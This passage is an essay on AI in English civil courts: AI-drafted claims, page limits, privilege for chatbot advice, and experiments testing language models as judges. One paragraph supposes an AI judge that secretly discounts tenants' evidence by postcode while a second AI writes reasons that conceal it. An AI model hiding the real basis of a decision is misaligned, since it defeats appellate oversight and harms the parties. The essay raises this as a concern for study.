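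He thinks this is urgent because he expects a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims. A person can now give a chatbot a rambling description of a grievance and get a passable claim in seconds. Court staff and judges need far longer to read it. Ten years ago the civil courts made a surplus of about £100 million a year, which might have paid for more judges, but the surplus disappeared in the pandemic. Briggs doubts that taxpayers will fund civil judges ahead of the criminal backlog, and he rules out raising court fees to keep people away. If he is right, AI could make decisions slower by making claims easier to start.

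New Law Journal reports that county court claims rose by 30% between 2022 and 2025, and that JUSTICE has asked whether ChatGPT was a factor. It may have been, but the total also includes companies pursuing debts in bulk, so it does not show how many individuals sued because AI had helped them.

The documents that litigants in person produce are a clearer problem. Rose reports that one litigant filed a 300-page skeleton argument. David Robinson, co-owner of the law firm Wildcat Law, told the Law Gazette that the firm's family team had often come across AI hallucinations from litigants in person.

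Birss accepts that AI-drafted material can be very long and wrong. But in the April 2026 speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, he said that litigants in person now quite often present their cases more clearly and coherently than he would have expected in the past. Other judges had told him the same. A High Court case from November 2026 is a good example. *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* (Rose, 2026) describes a couple in their seventies who could not afford legal advice and were appealing against an order that put their home at risk. They borrowed money from a relative to subscribe to a specialist AI research tool, and they won. Mr Justice Sweeting called their submissions "careful" and "reasonably focused" and let them recover the £1,488 subscription cost from the housing association. He also stressed that they had not used a free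 general chatbot.

The largest study of results, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), is less encouraging. It analysed about 2.8 million filings in the US federal courts and used writing style to estimate that AI had helped to write 13.9% of the complaints filed since AI tools became widespread, excluding those on standard forms. The complaints flagged as AI-assisted cited more law and came disproportionately from first-time litigants. They were no more likely to succeed than other complaints, and judges were more likely to dismiss them.

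This does not contradict Birss, because a clearly written claim can still be a bad one. AI may also encourage people to bring weak claims they would otherwise have dropped, which would lower the success rate even if AI improved every document it helped write. Briggs and Birss could also both be right. If AI cut the time needed to read the average claim by a quarter but increased the number of claims by half, judges' total reading time would still rise by about an eighth.

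### What a page limit would fix

To deal with the long documents, Birss proposes giving litigants perhaps five pages to explain their case and letting them attach as many exhibits as they want. He called this "incredibly simple". The Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal and some of the Business and Property Courts already have page limits, and he sees no good reason why the lower courts shouldn't have them too.

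A page limit would deal well with the 300-page skeleton argument. It is easy to understand and applies whether or not the litigant used AI, so there is no need to dispute which tool wrote what. A litigant can also ask the chatbot to shorten its draft. But the chatbot may drop the one point that mattered, such as a missed deadline that defeats the landlord's claim, without the litigant noticing. Judges would need to be able to allow extra pages and to ask about obvious gaps at the hearing.

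If exhibits are unlimited, a litigant could get round the five-page limit by attaching the other 295 pages as an exhibit. The rule would have to bar argument from exhibits, and someone at the court would have to enforce that. A limit also wouldn't prevent invented cases, which fit easily into five pages, or reduce the number of claims. There might even be more claims if short ones are less daunting to write.

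Birss raised another problem that page limits would not solve. According to Rose, he said that AI could mask a litigant's lack of mental capacity. A judge who reads a confused handwritten letter may realise that its author needs somebody to conduct the case for them, but may miss this if a chatbot has turned the letter into five orderly pages.

### The broken window

People who take legal advice from a chatbot may also be creating evidence against themselves. In April 2026, Birss tested public ChatGPT by saying that his builder had broken his window while fixing his kitchen and asking whether he could sue. It answered "yes, potentially", explained negligence, breach of contract and the small claims procedure, and offered a more precise view if he gave it more details. Birss observed that a new client would have much the same conversation with a lawyer.

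Suppose the homeowner then admits that she leaned a ladder against the glass that morning. If she tells a solicitor, legal professional privilege protects the conversation and the builder cannot make her reveal it, but he may be able to if she tells ChatGPT.

One obstacle to protecting a person who asks a chatbot for legal advice is that legal advice privilege depends on who gives the advice. English judges developed the privilege for lawyers. They refused to extend it to patent agents in the 1980s, so Parliament extended it by statute. In *Prudential* (2013), the Supreme Court declined to extend it to accountants giving tax advice. The majority thought the existing limit was clear and any extension was a matter for Parliament. Lord Sumption dissented. An argument for covering chatbots would have to overcome the majority's decision.

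The other obstacle is that privilege requires confidentiality. In November 2025, the Upper Tribunal held that uploading confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain" and waives privilege. The case concerned lawyers who had used AI and filed fake citations, not a member of the public asking for advice. The tribunal's description is also factually questionable, since a chatbot company may store and learn from a conversation without publishing it. Birss said that there may be more to say about this, but that nobody can assume such exchanges are confidential.

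Birss takes no side on whether the law should change, but the reason for the privilege that he found most forceful favours the homeowner. The rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse is fair only if everybody can find out what the law is. Birss also thinks that a lawyer who uses a secure AI system to advise a client is unlikely to endanger the client's privilege. A homeowner with a solicitor could therefore have AI analyse her admission in private, while one who cannot afford a solicitor would do so at her own risk. A secure public service might solve the confidentiality problem, but *Prudential* would still limit the privilege to advice from lawyers.

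### People who cannot use the technology

Some people have no internet access or find the internet very hard to use. Birss ended his King's College speech by saying that the system must benefit them as much as anybody else. He suggested trusted intermediaries, who would use the technology on a person's behalf, and better access in public places such as libraries.

JUSTICE's survey suggests that these intermediaries would have a lot to do. Among people with a recent legal problem, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Users were also more likely to be male and employed. The survey recruited people online, so it probably missed most of those Birss had in mind. JUSTICE warns that the new tools may be widening the gap in access to justice.

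The Stanford interviews included a small version of his solution, since people at the courthouse who were uncomfortable with the chatbot could tell an interviewer what to type. That spares them the typing, but someone who can only think to ask about "renters rights" also needs a helper who knows to ask when the notice arrived and what it says. A library would have to train and pay that helper.

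## Whether AI should decide civil cases

A computer already makes one kind of decision in the English civil courts. When a creditor sues through Online Civil Money Claims, the courts' online service for debts, the debtor may admit owing the money but ask for time to pay. The debtor fills in a form about their finances, and a fixed formula calculates the weekly payment the court will order. Anyone dissatisfied with the result can ask a judge to reconsider it.

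Birss described this system at King's College in March 2024, in response to the worry that justice by algorithm would lack humanity. He shared the worry, but pointed out that court staff used to apply the formula from a sheet of paper and had no discretion to depart from it. Different parts of the court system had been using two slightly different formulas by accident, so two debtors with the same finances could receive different orders. Members of the rule committee chose one formula for the computer and annexed it to Practice Direction 51R, the rules that govern the service. Until then, nobody had clearly published the formula, though it had not exactly been secret.

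Birss thought it was perhaps ironic that digitising the process made it more transparent. The courts could have published the paper formula at any time. But a programmer needs one exact formula, so somebody had to choose between the two.

This supports few conclusions about language models. A debtor can check the weekly figure with a calculator, but she could not check a language model's answer that way, even if its developer published the billions of numbers inside it. The formula also never decides who is right, since the debtor has already admitted the debt. Birss accepted that the formula was much simpler than a language model and said that, as far as he knew, it had caused no difficulty. This is weak evidence, because a debtor who cannot afford her payments may not realise that a judge could reduce them. The same arrangement might work for AI, with a machine making the routine order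 and a judge reconsidering it for anyone who objects.

### If the machine decides better

Birss distrusts predictions about what machines will never do, so he does not base the case for human judges on them. In December 2024, he told patent lawyers that an AI able to take in far more data than a judge might one day make better decisions. He did not believe AI was anywhere near that yet, but would not bet against it getting there in the "not-too-distant future". Society would then have to choose, on grounds of ethics and human rights, which decisions to leave to people.

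This argument is more durable than one based on the machines' weaknesses, because a better model would not refute it. But it needs a reason to prefer a human judge even when the AI is more accurate. Birss's main reason is public trust, which could change. If people came to trust AI more than judges, the same argument would favour AI.

In Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, the retired Supreme Court judge argues that judging depends partly on impression and on moral and emotional response, and that AI cannot empathise with people. He also expects people to be less willing to accept losing a case if a machine decides it.

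Richard Susskind, who has written about technology and law for 45 years, thinks people who object that AI can't make judgements are confusing a process with its outcome. Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, quotes him comparing the question to asking "whether submarines can swim". He says people use judgement to handle uncertainty, which machines can handle in another way. He was writing about lawyers' work more than judges', and he allows that society may value human involvement in criminal law for its own sake.

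Susskind's reply is a good answer to the claim that AI must decide badly because it has no feelings. It does not answer the point about acceptance, or the view that a losing party is owed a hearing by another person. Researchers could measure whether people mind losing to a machine, but Birss cites no evidence on this.

### What AI judges did in experiments

Responding to people's feelings also has a drawback, as an experiment with American judges suggests. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had considered in an earlier study. The case came in four versions, with a defendant who was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and a lower court decision that either followed precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. Law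 students in the same experiment had behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to behave more like the judges, but failed.

The law professor Eric Posner described further experiments in an April 2026 lecture. In one, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner did not conclude that AI should take over from judges. He compared the models' rigidity to that of law students and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges.

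These results support Sumption's description of human judging better than they support his conclusion. If two defendants have the same legal case, it is hard to justify a better result for the more likeable one. But many legal rules require a judge to decide what is reasonable or fair, and a rigid decision-maker could apply those rules badly. A claim for an unpaid invoice usually needs less of this kind of judgment than a dispute about where a child should live, so the experiments fit Birss's suggestion that AI might decide the first kind of case and people keep deciding the second.

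An AI judge that ignores sympathy may still be too easily swayed by a good advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this on 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges had disagreed in every appeal, so no answer was uncontroversially right. Four AI models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments between them. Twenty AI set-ups then acted as judges, each reading the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side. Each advocate argued a randomly chosen side, so it should have won about half its contests if skill made no difference.

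Suttle and Lillis measured persuadability as the distance from that half. If two advocates meet in *n* trials and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of them, the judge's score is |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*. For example, the judge scores 50/200, or 0.25, if one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials. A judge unaffected by the advocates' skill scores about zero. Over 24,000 trials, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the AI judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and more than 90% of the time.

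A judge should be persuadable to some extent, or there would be no point in hearing argument. A low score can also be a bad sign. GPT-5-nano, a small model run on its minimal reasoning setting, had the lowest score in contests between the strongest and weakest advocates. Suttle and Lillis found evidence that some models seemed hard to persuade because they could not tell strong arguments from weak ones. It would help to know how often the stronger advocate wins before human judges, since good barristers win difficult cases too.

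Scottish Legal News' *Study* reports the researchers' concern that AI judges could favour parties with better lawyers or more sophisticated AI tools. This matters for small claims, where a company may have a much better tool than the customer it is suing. Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose hard cases, so the effect should be smaller in straightforward claims. Larger models were also somewhat harder to persuade than small ones.

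The experiments leave out much of what a small claims judge does. Posner and Saran used a simulated appeal, and Suttle and Lillis gave their AI judges three paragraphs of facts. In a real claim over a plumber's bill, the parties may agree about the law but disagree about whether the plumber mended the boiler, so an AI that applies rules perfectly could still decide the case wrongly by accepting the wrong person's account.

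### One AI to decide and another to explain

In December 2024, Birss imagined one AI system that analyses the material and decides the case, and a second that receives the decision and writes a judgment giving reasons for it. He asked whether we would tolerate this if the reasoning was cogent, but did not answer the question.

The arrangement would serve part of the purpose of a judgment. The losing party would have an explanation to read, and an appeal court could check whether the law supports the result. But writing reasons also tests a decision, because a judge who cannot justify the result she had in mind can change it. The second AI has to justify whatever result it is given, and it might justify the opposite result equally well. In the 15 appeals that Suttle and Lillis used, human judges had written opinions for both sides.

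Cogent reasons show that a result is defensible without showing how the decision-maker reached it. Suppose the first AI has learned to discount evidence from tenants in a particular postcode. The second writes reasons based on rent arrears and never mentions the postcode, because nothing in the decision revealed its influence. An appeal judge who reads only those reasons may find nothing wrong.

A single AI may have the same problem. Posner said in his lecture that AI systems produce plausible legal arguments, but that it is unclear whether those arguments motivated the decision. He thinks human judges' published reasons also differ from their real ones, though a human judge at least has the chance to notice the mismatch. On appeal, other judges can question her about the law only through what she wrote.

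AI can also write a judgment that looks real but is poorly reasoned. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how three models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. GPT-4.1 wrote the best ruling, which looked the most like a real one but scored only 37 out of 100 because its legal analysis was deeply flawed. Across the models, factual correctness averaged 72%, while legal reasoning was less than 40% accurate. Newer models have replaced all three, so the scores are out of date. The warning about convincing-looking rulings is still useful, because better prose makes a bad argument harder to spot.

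Birss had read research suggesting that it may become possible to explain why an AI reached its decision. For courts, this would have to involve tracing what affected the decision, not asking the model for reasons afterwards. In *The Mayflower Lecture 2025*, Dame Victoria Sharp, then President of the King's Bench Division, warned that opaque "black box" processes could undermine the law's legitimacy without proper regulation.

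### Bias in judges and machines

Birss's first reply to concerns about bias is that people are biased too. He gave the example of confirmation bias, the habit of looking for whatever supports one's existing theory, which judges train themselves to avoid. This is a good reason to compare AI with real judges instead of perfect ones, but it does not show which would be less biased.

Birss suggested that suitable training data and monitoring might deal with bias in AI. Suitable training data is the harder of the two to achieve, because past judgments may contain judges' prejudices, and somebody would have to distinguish patterns of prejudice from patterns that reflect the law.

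Monitoring is more promising, because researchers can test an AI in ways they cannot test a judge. They can submit the same claim a thousand times and change only the claimant's name, whereas a judge would remember the case. But such tests only find the biases that someone thought to look for. The court would also need to know enough about the parties to notice if one group was losing real cases unusually often.

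AI could make decisions more consistent, so that the result depended less on which judge a litigant got. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of how AI might fill gaps in contracts, found much more disagreement among people than among models, even when the models came from different families and received different prompts. However, models that tend to agree may also share mistakes, so having a second AI check the first could be a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

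### Small claims first, with a human appeal

Birss suggested in December 2024 that people might still make decisions about children and about whether someone had committed a crime, while AI decided large numbers of small money claims. The losing party in a money claim could then appeal to a human judge.

How much protection this gives depends on the kind of appeal. Under the debt formula, the judge can reconsider the whole matter. In an ordinary civil appeal, the judge normally just reviews the first decision for errors and does not hear the evidence again. Birss did not say which he meant. Full reconsideration would suit AI decisions better, since otherwise a human might never hear the witnesses.

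How well a right of appeal corrects AI's errors also depends on who appeals. Suppose AI decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. If one in five of the people who should have won appeals, and the judges decide every appeal correctly, they correct 10 errors and leave 40. If every loser appeals, the judges can correct all 50, but they have to hear all 1,000 cases, which saves no judicial time. Some of human judges' mistakes also go unappealed, so the arrangement could still be an improvement if AI made fewer mistakes than judges do, but the right of appeal would not make up for a poor first decision-maker.

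Susskind expects that by the early 2030s a human in the loop will worsen an AI system's performance more often than improve it. If this proves true of judging, some appeals from an AI to a human judge will replace right answers with wrong ones. Such appeals might still be worth having, because they give the losing party someone answerable for the result.

Lord Sales, the deputy president of the Supreme Court, warns that courts could require humans to check AI judgments while removing the work that teaches them how (Hilborne, 2026, *Sales*). Small claims are useful training for new judges, so giving those cases to AI could eventually leave the judges who hear appeals less skilled. Sales suggests training some lawyers, and perhaps judges, without AI.

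He is nevertheless open to an arrangement much like Birss's, in which AI could be a specialist first-instance decision-maker, subject to review by a human court. He named low-value civil disputes as an obvious place to experiment, but thinks serious criminal cases are plainly different. The European Court of Human Rights already accepts that specialist officials can make some decisions if courts supervise them properly. It also lets people waive parts of their right to a fair trial if they do so voluntarily and with enough information, so the parties could agree to use an AI judge.

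Sir Geoffrey Vos puts more weight on the parties' agreement. In April 2026, while still Master of the Rolls, he said in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026) that it was "inevitable" that machines would inform or direct routine judicial decisions, such as those on compensation for personal injury, because machines would be faster and cheaper. He expects that the parties will have to agree at first, and that their agreement will soon become automatic. But he would require fully informed consent and new legislation, and would keep human judges for final appeals. New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026) quotes him as saying that human judges "must be central to final justice decisions affecting people's lives".

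Consent would protect people who want a human judge, but it would make the scheme less useful for debts, because debtors who benefit from delay have a good reason to refuse the faster option. Consent is also less voluntary if the alternative is a very long wait. Birss did not mention consent in his suggestion, so he may have meant a compulsory first decision by AI, which would need a stronger justification.

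Vos identified legal obstacles too. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", and he said that whether a machine could ever be one is a massively difficult question. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, also seems to prevent fully automated decisions that affect people's legal rights. Lord Briggs considers whether to let AI decide cases a democratic choice. According to Wiggin's *AI and Justice*, he suggests that litigants may accept a decision by AI below a certain threshold.

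### People at the heart of the system

In March 2024 Birss said he could not imagine a legal system without people at its heart "as key representatives and decision makers". Nine months later he said he could see AI deciding small claims. The two statements are consistent if by "key" decision makers he meant the judges who hear serious cases and appeals.

These positions fit together less well given Birss's reason for wanting people at the heart of the system, which is that the public must trust it. For many people, a small claim may be their only experience of a civil court, and someone who lost a claim decided by AI and did not appeal would never have had a human decide their case. Birss could reasonably answer that the stakes are low and that a quick decision by AI may be better than a slow one by a judge, but he would need evidence that the people concerned agree.

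Birss's later remark that AI decisions would need legislation leaves the idea open, as does the Position Statement, but it is unclear how much legislation he would want. The debt formula was introduced by a practice direction, without a dedicated Act of Parliament. Vos asks for legislative changes after "a mature and careful debate", and another practice direction would be a poor substitute for that.
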